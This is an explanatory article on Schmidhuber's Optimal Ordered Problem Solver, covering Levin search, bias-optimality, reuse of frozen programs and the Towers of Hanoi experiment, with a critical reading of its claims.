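# Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS): program search that reuses earlier solutions

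## Levin search and the cost of starting from scratch

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) solves a sequence of problems by searching for computer programs. It keeps every program that solves a problem so that later searches can reuse it. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed OOPS at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and first described it in a technical report of 31 July 2002, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. A short version, *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002), appeared at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the full article, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. Schmidhuber also proposed OOPS as a component of the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

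"Ordered" refers to the sequence of problems. "Optimal" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. That meaning comes from Levin search, an algorithm Leonid Levin published in 1973 that forms the core of OOPS.

### How Levin search works

In this setting, a problem is a procedure for checking proposed solutions. It takes any finite string of symbols and outputs 1 if the string solves the problem and 0 if it does not. For a maze, the procedure follows the proposed moves and checks whether they end at the exit. For an integral, it differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the integrand. A solution is often easy to check even when it is hard to find. The searcher generates candidate solutions by running programs, then checks their outputs.

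There are infinitely many programs, so a search needs a rule for which to try first. This rule, called its bias, is a probability distribution $P$ over programs. In the simplest case, a program is a string of tokens (single instructions), every token is equally probable, and a program's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Long programs therefore start with very small probabilities. A designer who knows something about the problem can assign higher probabilities to tokens that are likely to be useful.

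Levin search turns the bias into a timetable:

1. Set a time limit $T = 1$.
2. Test every program $q$ whose running time, including the time to check its output, is below $P(q) \cdot T$. Cut off any program that reaches this allowance.
3. If no program has solved the problem, double $T$ and go back to step 2.

Nobody needs to know the running times beforehand, and a program stuck in an endless loop does no harm, because its allowance runs out.

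Suppose two programs solve a problem. Program A has probability 1/4 and needs 100 steps; program B has probability 1/64 and needs 3. At $T = 128$, A may run for 32 steps and B for 2, so neither finishes. At $T = 256$, the allowances are 64 and 4, so B finishes and the search ends. A would not have finished until $T = 512$, when its allowance reaches 128. B is sixteen times less probable than A but finishes first because it needs far fewer steps. The order depends on the ratio of time to probability, which is 400 for A and 192 for B.

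Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, explained why this ratio is the right one in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986). Suppose a gambling house offers bets with the same prize but different prices and chances of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before the first win should always take the bet with the highest chance of winning per dollar. In program search, computing time takes the place of dollars, so candidates should be tested in order of increasing $t/P$. Levin search does this approximately, without knowing any $t$ in advance.

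The approximation adds steps. A round with limit $T$ takes at most $T$ steps, since the probabilities sum to no more than 1, so the nine rounds of the example take at most 511 steps. In general, the final limit can overshoot $t/P$ by a factor of 2, and the earlier rounds together can take nearly as many steps as the last one, so the total is below $4t/P$. Solomonoff gives $2t/P$ for the same procedure, and Schmidhuber also attributes a factor of only 2 to the doubling, so the count here is more pessimistic. A version that runs all programs in parallel, each with its share of the processor, avoids the repeated work and needs only $t/P$ steps. But it has to keep every unfinished program in memory, which takes far more storage, as Solomonoff pointed out in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*.

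### What "optimal" means here

Schmidhuber made the idea of a fair timetable into a definition. Take a class of problems, a set of candidate solutions, and a bias $P(q \mid r)$ that assigns each candidate $q$ a probability given the problem $r$. Let $t(q, r)$ be the time it takes to create and test $q$ on $r$. A searcher is *n-bias-optimal* if, for any total search time $T_{max}$, it is guaranteed to solve every problem $r$ that has a solution $p$ with

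$$t(p, r) \le P(p \mid r)\, T_{max} / n.$$

With $n = 1$ the searcher is called bias-optimal, and it finds a solution within the total time if that solution's runtime fits into its own share of the total. With $n = 8$ the search may take up to eight times as long. For program B above, a bias-optimal searcher must succeed within 192 steps, and an 8-bias-optimal one within 1,536.

Bias-optimality is relative to the bias, which is the searcher's probability distribution over programs. If that distribution gives every useful program a tiny probability, the searcher can be bias-optimal and still find nothing in a lifetime. Schmidhuber concedes that bias-optimality is a restricted notion and not always the most appropriate one.

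Levin search has a second property, which sounds more impressive. Suppose some program $p$, unknown to anyone, solves problems of a certain class in $f(k)$ steps, where $k$ is the size of the problem and the count includes checking. Levin search then solves them in at most a constant times $f(k)/P(p)$ steps. Since $P(p)$ does not depend on $k$, the search time grows with problem size no faster than the running time of the best program there is. In the language of complexity theory it has the optimal order of growth. (The 2004 article misprints the factor as $P(p)$ at this point, which would make the search faster than the program it is looking for. Its later bound, $k/P(p)$ for a program that needs $k$ steps, is right.)

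The factor $1/P(p)$ can make the search impractically slow. If $p$ is 100 bits long and every bit is a coin toss, its probability is $2^{-100}$, and the search takes about $10^{30}$ times as long as running the program itself. Order-of-growth notation omits such constants. Schmidhuber uses a remark by Levin as a motto in his article: "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." Years later, Schaul and Schmidhuber still named this constant in *Towards Practical Universal Search* as the reason the method had been used so little in practice.

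Marcus Hutter, also at IDSIA, found a way to remove the multiplicative factor. The algorithm in his *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) spends a tenth of its time listing proofs, looking for ones that show that some program solves the problem correctly within a stated time bound. It spends another tenth computing those bounds and the remaining 80 percent running whichever program has the best bound so far. The total time is at most five times the proven bound of the fastest such program, plus a constant and the time needed to compute the bound. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof. It is added only once, so it stops mattering for large enough problems, but those may be larger than any a computer will ever face.

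### Learning from earlier problems

Levin's and Hutter's searches both start from scratch every time. Solomonoff once criticized the General Problem Solver, a celebrated early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for the same flaw, complaining that it would take just as long to solve the same problem the next day. Learning from experience can only shrink the constants in the running time, not its growth rate, but in practice the constants account for nearly all of that time.

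The obvious remedy is to change the bias after each success, as Solomonoff proposed in 1986. Levin had shown only that the search is within some constant factor of the best possible. Solomonoff argued that this factor is 2 if the probability distribution already contains everything the searcher knows about the problem. Improving a problem solver then means putting more knowledge into the distribution, and the most natural source is the problems it has already solved.

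Solomonoff's example is a machine that learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". It has seven symbols for building programs: three for the parts of the input and four for the arithmetic operations. The program "first number, second number, add" has probability 1/343 at the start. After many such examples, the machine can learn that solutions nearly always begin with the first number and continue with the second, which leaves one symbol to guess. It can then learn that the sign in the input predicts this last symbol, which brings the probability of the right program close to 1.

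For the general case, Solomonoff proposed compression. After solving each problem, the system looks for a shorter joint description of the old data and the new solution, spending about as long on this as it spent on the problem. Shorter descriptions correspond to higher probabilities, so patterns that the solutions share become quicker to reuse. In Solomonoff's example, a solution takes a microsecond to test and has probability $10^{-16}$, so the search for it would last more than three centuries. If compression halves the length of its description, the probability rises to $10^{-8}$ and the search takes 100 seconds.

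Such a system needs the right problems in the right order. If the trainer already knows a solution to a problem, the ratio $t/P$ for that solution estimates, before the search begins, how long the machine will need. Solomonoff called this ratio the problem's "conceptual jump size". If the jump is too large, the trainer should insert easier problems, of little interest in themselves, whose solutions supply the missing pieces. The trainer can build such a sequence by starting from a hard problem with a known solution, breaking the solution into simpler functions, setting a problem for each, and presenting the problems in reverse order.

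In 1986 this was mostly a plan. Solomonoff wrote that "very little has been programmed", and the only program written for the system compressed text. In December 2002 he presented a newer version at the NIPS workshop *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search*. Schmidhuber, who had organised the workshop with Hutter, presented OOPS there. In his abstract, Solomonoff described plain Levin search as practical only for very small problems and updating as the way to bring harder ones within reach. He called the training sequence perhaps the most critical component. He later described OOPS as "inspired in part by my work in this area".

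Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) had meanwhile built and tested a simpler learner in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They first tried Levin search with a well-chosen set of instructions on a maze with 952 free fields, where the agent could sense only whether the way was clear ahead, to the left or to the right. After 97 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program that made the agent go forward to the fifth opening on the left, turn left, and do all this six times. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, failed to solve the maze within a billion steps when it had similarly incomplete information, but needed only about 700,000 steps when it could see its exact position.

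Adaptive Levin Search adds a rule that updates a table of the probability of each instruction at each program position. When a search succeeds, the rule moves the probability of every instruction in the winning program a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards 1, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives at that position by $1 - \gamma$. With nine equally likely instructions and $\gamma = 0.32$, the successful instruction rises from 0.11 to 0.40 and each of the others falls to 0.08.

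The test was a smaller maze with seven goals at increasing distances. The learner had to find the first four, then the first five, and so on, making ten passes through each set. The table gives the steps, in thousands, that Schmidhuber and colleagues counted on the first pass through each set.

| Goals | Plain Levin search | Adaptive, probabilities reset for each new set | Adaptive, never reset |
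|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| 1–5 | 1,024 | 382 | 487 |
| 1–6 | 10,530 | 553 | 192 |
| 1–7 | 27,820 | 650 | 289 |

On the full set, learning cut the search by a factor of 43 with resets and 96 without. These figures are for the best learning rates, which the experimenters found by trying every value from 0.01 to 0.95. The table does not include the computation used for that tuning. Without resets, large learning rates failed on many goals. Even at the best rates, both adaptive versions were slower than plain search on the easiest set, and on the second set the learner that kept its earlier experience did worse than the one that discarded it. The experimenters attributed this to overtraining, meaning that the probabilities had become too closely fitted to the first four goals. They added a procedure that undoes changes to the table when the rate of reward has not improved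 since, which reduced the figures in the last row to 405 and 230.

Suppose the next problem needs a five-instruction program that differs from the last solution at every position. One update with $\gamma = 0.32$ multiplies the probability of the needed program by $0.68^5$, about 0.15, so the search for it takes about seven times longer. After three such updates in a row, it takes more than three hundred times longer.

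In presenting OOPS, Schmidhuber objected that Adaptive Levin Search does not guarantee that the search stays close to optimal with respect to its initial bias. Each single search is still near-bias-optimal with respect to the latest probability table, but the contents of that table depend on a learning rate set by hand. The rule for changing the probabilities is also fixed, so the system cannot learn a better one.

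Solomonoff's proposal is less open to the second complaint, since it treats updating as one more problem for the system to work on. The first complaint still applies, but less strongly. Compression is a more principled guide for updates than a learning rate, but probabilities have to sum to 1, so raising one program's probability lowers those of others. OOPS avoids this tradeoff by freezing successful programs in memory instead of raising their probabilities.

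## How OOPS stores, reuses and searches for programs

For each new task, OOPS runs two Levin searches side by side. One tries to extend the most recent successful program, and the other looks for a fresh program. OOPS then permanently stores, or "freezes", the first program that succeeds. Later programs can run or copy its code but cannot change it.

The usual aim is a universal solver, a single program that solves every instance of a problem class. Schmidhuber gives the example of the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The $n$-th task is to find one program that gives the right answer for every number up to $n$. OOPS proceeds as follows:

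1. Set a time limit $T = 2$.
2. Spend up to $T/2$ on programs that begin with the latest successful program, including that program on its own. Test them on task $n$ only.
3. Spend up to $T/2$ on fresh programs, which start in the free memory after the frozen code. Test them on all tasks from 1 to $n$.
4. If neither search has succeeded, double $T$ and go back to step 2.
5. Freeze the successful program and move on to task $n + 1$.

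### Why an extension cannot spoil earlier tasks

Adding code to a working program usually risks breaking it, but OOPS can safely test extensions on the new task alone because its programs are self-delimiting. Such a program runs while the search is still writing it, and the search adds a token only when execution reaches the empty address just after the last one. Before that, the program may loop through its existing tokens for a long time.

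Suppose task 1 is to write "1" and task 2 is to write "12". The frozen program for task 1 is the single token "write 1". On task 2, this token runs and execution reaches the end of the code with the task unsolved. The search then tries "write 2" as the next token, which solves the task. On task 1, the longer program still stops after its first token, because that token solves the task. In the same way, a program that solves tasks 1 to $n - 1$ never runs past its last token on any of them, so tokens added after it cannot affect those tasks.

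Extensions can also accumulate special cases without ever producing a general method, which is why OOPS searches for fresh programs too. A fresh program has to solve every task so far, and its running times on all of them count against its time allowance. OOPS therefore keeps extending the old program until solving everything anew takes less time. If the fresh program turns out to be a universal solver, later tasks take little more than the time to run it, since there are no tokens left to guess.

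Sometimes only the latest task matters, for instance when each task is to find a shorter path through the same maze. OOPS can then test fresh programs on that task alone.

### Three ways to reuse a frozen program

A new program can use any frozen program, not just the latest, provided the programming language has instructions for doing so. The language Schmidhuber wrote for the experiments had 73 tokens. If they are all equally likely and a new task needs a five-token program that OOPS has already frozen, the probability of writing that program again from scratch is $(1/73)^5$, about 5 in 10 billion. Calling it takes two tokens, one that gives the program's number and one that runs it, so the probability of the call is $(1/73)^2$, about 1 in 5,300, which is almost 400,000 times as high.

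A program can also copy frozen code into its task's working memory, edit the copy and run the result. This helps only with long programs. Suppose the new task needs a 20-token program that differs from a frozen one in a single token. The probability of writing it from scratch is roughly 1 in $10^{37}$. If copying, editing and running take eight tokens, the probability is roughly 1 in $10^{15}$. A five-token program would be more likely to be written from scratch than produced with those eight tokens.

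The third method is to let frozen code guide the search for the rest of the program. A program's prefix is the part already written and running, and its suffix is the tokens that may still follow. A prefix can change the probabilities of its own possible suffixes. One instruction, `boostq`, goes through a frozen program and raises the probability that the search will choose each of its tokens next. Every token starts with a probability of 1/73, and each boost adds 73 to both that token's numerator and the denominator shared by all tokens.

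If the frozen program has five different tokens, each of them rises from 1/73 to 74/438, or about 0.17. Each of the other 68 falls to 1/438, or about 0.002. Now suppose that the new task needs the same five tokens in a different order, so that calling the old program is no help. A prefix of two tokens can boost them, and the whole seven-token program then has probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{73}\right)^2 \left(\tfrac{74}{438}\right)^5 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-8}.$$

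This is 54 times the probability of writing the five tokens without a boost. With these numbers, boosting raises the probability only when the suffix has at least four tokens, because for shorter suffixes the two extra tokens lower the probability more than the boost raises it.

OOPS also searches through programs that change the search itself, which Schmidhuber calls metasearching. When a prefix changes the probabilities, the new ones apply only to continuations of that prefix, and OOPS restores the old ones when it abandons the prefix. A bad change therefore wastes only that prefix's share of the search time. Adaptive Levin Search instead used a fixed rule to change one probability table for all later searches. In OOPS, a prefix that changes probabilities competes for time on the same terms as any other program, so the system can learn when a change is worth making.

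The learning still depends on what the designer provides. Schmidhuber wrote `boostq` by hand, and OOPS discovers only when to use it and on which program. The language also has instructions that raise or lower a single token's probability and store whole distributions for later use. OOPS could in principle assemble other updating rules from these, but the prefixes needed would be longer and so less probable.

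### Searching with limited memory

Levin search assumes unlimited storage, but a real computer has to reuse its memory, and each tested program leaves changes that could affect the next test. OOPS handles this with a depth-first search procedure called *Try*, which follows one program prefix as far as its time allowance permits, then steps back and tests the next alternative.

*Try* runs the current prefix on the current tasks, one instruction per task in turn, and adds up the time. Each task has its own working memory. If the prefix causes an error on any task, *Try* discards it at once. If a task needs a new token, *Try* tests each possible token by calling itself on the longer prefix. The longer prefix's probability is the old prefix's probability times the new token's probability. *Try* stops running a prefix when its total time on the tasks exceeds its probability times the time limit.

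Suppose each of the two searches has a million steps. With 73 equally likely tokens, a two-token prefix may run for 187 steps and a three-token prefix for only 2. The time spent by the first two tokens counts towards the third, so if a two-token prefix runs for 50 steps before it requests another token, no continuation can run until the time limit has doubled five times. The allowance of a prefix also covers all its continuations, because their probabilities add up to no more than its own, so the whole search stays within its time limit.

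Before *Try* changes a memory cell for the first time on a branch, it saves the old value on a stack. When it leaves the branch, it restores the saved values, including any probabilities that the prefix changed. It restores only the cells that the branch changed, so undoing the changes takes at most about as long as making them. The search also runs a shared prefix only once, instead of rerunning it for each continuation.

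### What the factor of 8 guarantees

Suppose a program with probability $P$ solves the current tasks in $k$ steps. A bias-optimal searcher would find a solution within $k/P$ steps. Schmidhuber argues that OOPS needs at most eight times as many. It loses a factor of 2 by splitting its time between extensions and fresh programs, another 2 by doubling the time limit, and another 2 by undoing changes:

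$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times \frac{k}{P} = \frac{8k}{P}.$$

OOPS is therefore 8-bias-optimal. The factor of 8 excludes overheads such as measuring time and switching between tasks. With those included, Schmidhuber expected a slowdown by a factor of less than about 100 on the computers of the time. The stricter count used above for Levin search allows a factor of 4 for the doubling, which gives 16 instead of 8, but the argument holds with either number.

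The size of $k/P$ matters far more. Suppose the five-token program from the earlier example runs for 100 steps. The search is 8-bias-optimal whether or not OOPS can call this program. If it can, the bound is about 4.3 million steps, or two to four seconds on Schmidhuber's computer. If OOPS has to write the program afresh, the bound is about 1.7 trillion steps, or ten to nineteen days.

OOPS is thus optimal only relative to its initial probabilities and frozen code. The guarantee compares it with an ideal searcher that has the same language and stored programs, so it does not establish whether freezing whole programs is the best way to use experience. Solomonoff's proposal to compress earlier solutions would produce a different probability distribution, and the proof does not show which approach is better. The guarantee also applies to only one search at a time, so it does not limit how long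 OOPS takes on a sequence of tasks compared with another way of learning from them.

Schmidhuber uses search time to measure bias. The longer a near-optimal search takes, the weaker its bias towards the task. On this view, a search that takes years shows only that the initial probabilities or the stored programs were poor. This is consistent, but it means that a slow search can never count as evidence against the optimality of OOPS.

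No hardware can make up for a sufficiently poor bias. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of computation, might need less than a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps. An additional 300-bit program of the same kind would remain out of reach for centuries.

Schmidhuber's claims about OOPS became more cautious between 2002 and 2004. The 2002 technical report described the method as "optimally fast", while his 2003 overview, *The New AI*, and the 2004 article called it "in a certain sense time-optimal". In 2002 Schmidhuber expected OOPS to scale to large problems in "essentially unbeatable fashion"; the 2004 article changed this to "bias-optimal fashion".

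OOPS cannot detect when it has found the best possible universal solver, so it keeps searching for alternatives. The 2002 preprint limited the time wasted on this search to at most half of all future time. That limit included the share given to fresh programs but not the loss from doubling the time limit on each round. The 2004 article corrected the figure to three quarters, though the waste can approach four fifths if every repeated round counts in full.

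### When stored programs help and when they hurt

Freezing a program does not lower the probability of any other program, because the instructions for calling and copying frozen programs are part of the language from the start. Before OOPS has frozen anything, a program that tries to call program 1 stops with an error. Once program 1 exists, the same call works. The search had already set aside time for such calls when they failed, so OOPS remains near-bias-optimal with respect to its original probabilities however many programs it stores. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a design for desktop computers that also reuses earlier solutions, but it adjusts the probabilities of the grammar rules from which it builds programs, so raising one rule's probability lowers that of others.

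Reuse in OOPS still has drawbacks, most of which apply whether or not earlier programs help. If ten of the 73 tokens serve only for reuse, removing them would make any five-token program built from the other 63 about twice as probable. Half the search time goes to extensions of the latest program, even when that program is irrelevant to the new task. Calls that used to fail immediately can now run until their allowance is used up, so a search may take longer in practice, although the bound stays the same.

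Requiring OOPS to find a universal solver can add more search time. To extend an old program, OOPS first runs it on the new task. If this causes an error, OOPS cannot extend the program and has to find a fresh one that solves the old and new tasks together, which may be much harder than solving the new task alone. Schmidhuber's assurance that earlier solutions will "not do much harm" is therefore most reliable when fresh programs need to solve only the new task.

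A growing store also becomes harder to use. The language has tokens for the numbers 0 to 5, so a program can call stored program 2 with two tokens. The number 11 takes three tokens to compute, for example by doubling 5 and adding 1, so calling stored program 11 takes four tokens and is about 5,300 times less probable than calling program 2. Schmidhuber expected later programs to consist increasingly of knowledge about how to find and edit earlier ones. This is plausible, but the proof does not guarantee it.

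Schmidhuber also concedes that working through a badly chosen sequence of training tasks can take longer than solving the final task directly, and that OOPS, given a single hard task, does not invent easier ones whose solutions it could freeze first. A program may set subgoals for itself as it runs, but OOPS freezes nothing until some program has solved the whole task. The speed-up comes from information that someone else has put into the order of the tasks. Systems that invent their own tasks came later.

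*Try* must also be able to undo everything a program does. That is easy in a simulation, but a real robot arm that has knocked over a glass cannot restore the earlier state. In 2002 Schmidhuber wrote that OOPS becomes a "heuristic method" in such environments. He softened this concession in the 2004 article, as he did his claims, and wrote that OOPS loses "parts of its theoretical foundation".

OOPS also does not try to predict future tasks. Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial $n$, the left box contains $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box contains $2^n$. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a search for the strategy that would have worked best so far settles on "open the left box". A learner that had worked out the pattern would switch to the right box in trial 10, when it contains 1,024 francs and the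 left box contains 1,000.

A more general objection is that experience should not help at all. For most pairs of programs, knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the related "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. If tasks came at random from the set of all possible tasks, the frozen programs would almost always be useless.

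Schmidhuber replies that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over a finite set of problems, and that no such distribution exists for an infinite set. Real tasks are also far from random. Teachers choose exercises with similar solutions, and in optimization each task differs from the last only in requiring a better result. This answers the objection from the theorems, but it also means any gain from reuse depends on how closely the tasks are related. OOPS can exploit such a relation if a short program can express it in the given language, which depends on how the tasks and instructions are chosen.

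## The experiment with the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 were meant to teach it recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. The other 30 were instances of the Towers of Hanoi. By the third, OOPS had found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

### Searching for a program instead of moves

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring them all to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg to another, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

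The largest disk can move only when all the others are together on one peg. The player therefore has to move $n - 1$ disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the $n - 1$ disks back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$, which gives

$$M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and thirty take more than a billion.

The same reasoning gives a short program for moving $n$ disks from a source peg to a destination peg:

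1. If $n = 0$, stop.
2. Move $n - 1$ disks from the source to the spare peg, by this same procedure.
3. Move the remaining disk from the source to the destination.
4. Move the $n - 1$ disks from the spare peg to the destination, by this same procedure.

Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, but the same few instructions solve the puzzle for any number of disks. With thirty disks there are $3^{30}$ positions, about 200 trillion, and a search through them has no measure of progress because the only reward comes when the tower is finished. A search through programs only has to find those few instructions, and it can test them on three disks, where they run quickly.

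### The setup

Schmidhuber modelled his language of 73 tokens on Forth, in which instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack of numbers and leave their results there. Sixty-eight tokens were general instructions for arithmetic, copying, calling procedures and changing the search probabilities. Two wrote a 1 or a 2, and three were specific to Hanoi. Of these three, one moved a disk from the source peg to the destination, and the other two each swapped the roles of two pegs. An illegal move ended the program. The system took about a dozen pages of C code and ran on a 1.5 GHz PC at one to two million steps per second.

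Schmidhuber first ran OOPS on the Hanoi tasks without any training. After a week, it had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks. He then put 30 easier tasks before the Hanoi tasks. Given a number $n$, the program had to write $n$ 1s followed by $n$ 2s, such as 111222 for $n = 3$. He called this problem "seemingly unrelated" to Hanoi, but chose it because it also has a recursive solution: write a 1, call the same procedure for $n - 1$, and write a 2.

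In both halves of the sequence, task $n$ was to find one program that worked for every size up to $n$.

### The run

The table gives the total number of steps since the start of the run at which OOPS solved each task.

| Task | Total steps | Time | Successful program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 2s, $n = 1$ | 480,000 | under 1 second | 2 tokens |
| $n = 2$ | 10 million | 10 seconds | extended to 6 tokens |
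| $n = 3$ | 100 million | 1 minute | extended to 11 tokens |
| $n = 4$ | 2.85 billion | under 1 hour | extended to 19 tokens |
| $n = 5$ | 3 billion | a few minutes later | extended to 26 tokens |
| $n = 6$ | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | fresh program, 5 tokens |
| $n = 7$ to $30$ | 30.7 billion | 20 milliseconds later | same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 30.7 billion | under 1 millisecond later | 1 token |
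| 2 disks | 260 billion | more than 1 day | fresh program, 8 tokens |
| 3 disks | 541 billion | about 3 days | fresh program, 10 tokens |
| 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion | about 4 days | same program |

Up to $n = 5$, OOPS kept adding tokens to its first program, which grew into a collection of special cases. At $n = 6$, finding a new program for all six sizes took less time than extending the old one again. The new program was recursive and worked for every $n$, so the remaining 24 Hanoi tasks needed almost no search.

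The program for two disks was again a special case, which Schmidhuber called "somewhat bizarre". The ten-token program for three disks was a universal solver. Schmidhuber showed this by analysing the program, since success on thirty sizes could not prove that it worked for every size.

In total, OOPS tested 94 billion prefixes and executed fewer than four instructions per prefix on average, because most soon failed or used up their time. The solver took 33 billion steps on the 30-disk puzzle, or about 31 per move. Such long runs are why the last 27 tasks increased the total by a quarter even though OOPS had already found the program that solved them.

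Schmidhuber described the method as "really quick" because the entire run took only 20 times as long as the solver needs for 30 disks. That ratio depends on the number of disks in the last task. If the sequence had stopped at 20 disks, the run would have taken about 17,000 times as long as the solver needs for 20 disks. For 40 disks or more, running the solver takes so long that the search would add little to the total time.

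### How the earlier solver sped up the search

The universal Hanoi solver is

(c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp).

It does not call the earlier solver, which would only write 1s and 2s. Instead, its first three tokens use that solver to change the search for the remaining seven. The token `c3` puts the number 3 on the stack, `dec` lowers it to 2, and `boostq` boosts every token of frozen program 2. That program is the recursive solver for the 1s and 2s:

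(defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp).

Three of its tokens are also useful for Hanoi. `defnp` begins a procedure that stops when its input is 0 and otherwise lowers the input by 1. `calltp` makes the procedure call itself, and `endnp` completes the procedure and runs it. The numbers of the other instructions go between these tokens. The program for the 1s and 2s uses instructions 1 and 2, which write the two digits, and the Hanoi program uses instructions 3, 4 and 5, which move a disk and swap pegs. Schmidhuber's article numbers the three Hanoi instructions inconsistently, so the program can't be read reliably token by token, but it has the structure of the standard solution, with two recursive calls and a disk move between them.

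The benefit of the boost follows from the probabilities. Before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber had boosted six tokens by hand: `c3`, `c4`, `c5`, `boostq`, `dec` and `by2`, which doubles a number. Each of them then had a probability of 74/511, or about 0.14, and every other token had 1/511. The prefix (c3 dec boostq) consists entirely of boosted tokens, so its probability is about 0.003. It boosts five more tokens, after which each boosted token has a probability of 74/876. The probability of the whole program is therefore

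$$\left(\tfrac{74}{511}\right)^3 \left(\tfrac{74}{876}\right)^7 \approx 9.3 \times 10^{-11}.$$

The next table compares this with other ways of reaching the same seven-token procedure. The first three probabilities are Schmidhuber's. The fourth follows from the same rule and assumes the shorter prefix (c2 boostq), which is more probable when there are no manual boosts.

| Boosts by hand | Boost from the earlier solver | Probability |
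|---|---|---|
| no | no | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| yes | no | $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| yes | yes | $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| no | yes | $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |

Schmidhuber concluded that training had sped up the search "by a factor of 1000 or so", reducing it from several years to a few days. The factor is a ratio of probabilities, and nobody timed the full search without training. The two actual runs support only a much weaker claim. OOPS found the solver after about three days with training, and had not found it after seven days without training.

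The table also shows that the speed-up required both kinds of boost. Of the seven tokens, three supply the numbers of Hanoi instructions and four handle the recursion. Schmidhuber's boosts made the number tokens more probable and the recursion tokens less probable, which on balance halved the probability of the procedure. The boost from the earlier solver had the opposite effect on the two groups of tokens, and alone it would have made the procedure about 50 times less probable. Only the two kinds of boost together made all seven tokens more probable, so the factor of 1,000 measures how much OOPS's learning helped when Schmidhuber's boosts were already in place.

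### What the designer supplied

The three recursion tokens helped OOPS the most. Schmidhuber had assembled them by hand from 33 simpler instructions, and they already contained the two hardest parts of a recursive program, the countdown and the stopping rule. OOPS had to discover that these tokens were useful and work out what to put between them.

The peg-swapping instructions were similarly convenient, because the recursive solution consists of little more than swapping the roles of the pegs and moving a disk. Each task also came with the number of disks and a symbol for each peg. The five task-specific instructions were numbered 1 to 5, so a program could refer to each with a single token. Schmidhuber also changed the boosts by hand when the Hanoi tasks began, replacing `c1` and `c2` with `c3`, `c4` and `c5`, so OOPS did not have to detect that the problem had changed.

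He acknowledged most of these choices as sources of bias. He also calculated that if the language contained only the seven instructions in the Hanoi procedure, all equally likely, the procedure would have a probability of $(1/7)^7$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, and OOPS could solve the 10-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any training. (The procedure has only six different tokens, since one occurs twice, so the correct probability is about three times higher.) By his figures, removing the unneeded instructions would have made the procedure 13,000 times more probable than training did.

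An informal re-implementation, cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, goes further in this direction. It has only four instructions. One moves a disk, two swap pegs, and one calls the most recent frozen program and then restores the roles of the pegs. It finds a six-token recursive solution for three disks after 3,232 candidates, in about 12 milliseconds. The search omits the time allowances and the changes to the probabilities, so it does not replicate OOPS, but it illustrates how easy the problem becomes when the instructions closely match the solution.

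Schmidhuber replied to such objections that he wanted to illustrate how the method works, not to find the best initial bias for these problems. The experiment succeeds as an illustration, because OOPS was not programmed to boost the tokens of its earlier solver and found the prefix that does so by searching among billions of others. But this is a single case of transfer between two kinds of problem, and Schmidhuber chose the first kind in the hope that it would help with the second. The search for the universal solver for the 1s and 2s did not benefit from the five tasks before it. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often OOPS would benefit from earlier tasks that were not chosen to help.

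### Comparison with other systems

In the short version of the article, Schmidhuber called OOPS the first general system to learn a universal solver for the Towers of Hanoi. Earlier learning systems had solved only small versions of the puzzle. Charles Anderson's 1986 reinforcement learner solved it for up to three disks, and Pat Langley's 1985 system, which learned rules for choosing moves, solved it for up to five. Planning programs, which search through possible moves without learning, tended to fail beyond 15 disks, according to the planning researcher Jana Koehler.

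These numbers measure different abilities. The planners worked from the rules of the puzzle and had to find every move, while OOPS had a training sequence and ready-made tools for recursion. Schmidhuber pointed out that the planners had only the instructions they needed, whereas OOPS had to choose from more than 70, most of them useless for Hanoi. This made its search harder, but the extra instructions included the ones that made a ten-token solution possible. Without training, OOPS did no better in a week than Anderson's learner and worse than Langley's. The jump to 30 disks shows the advantage of searching for programs once a suitable program is within reach, but it is weaker evidence of how well OOPS learns.

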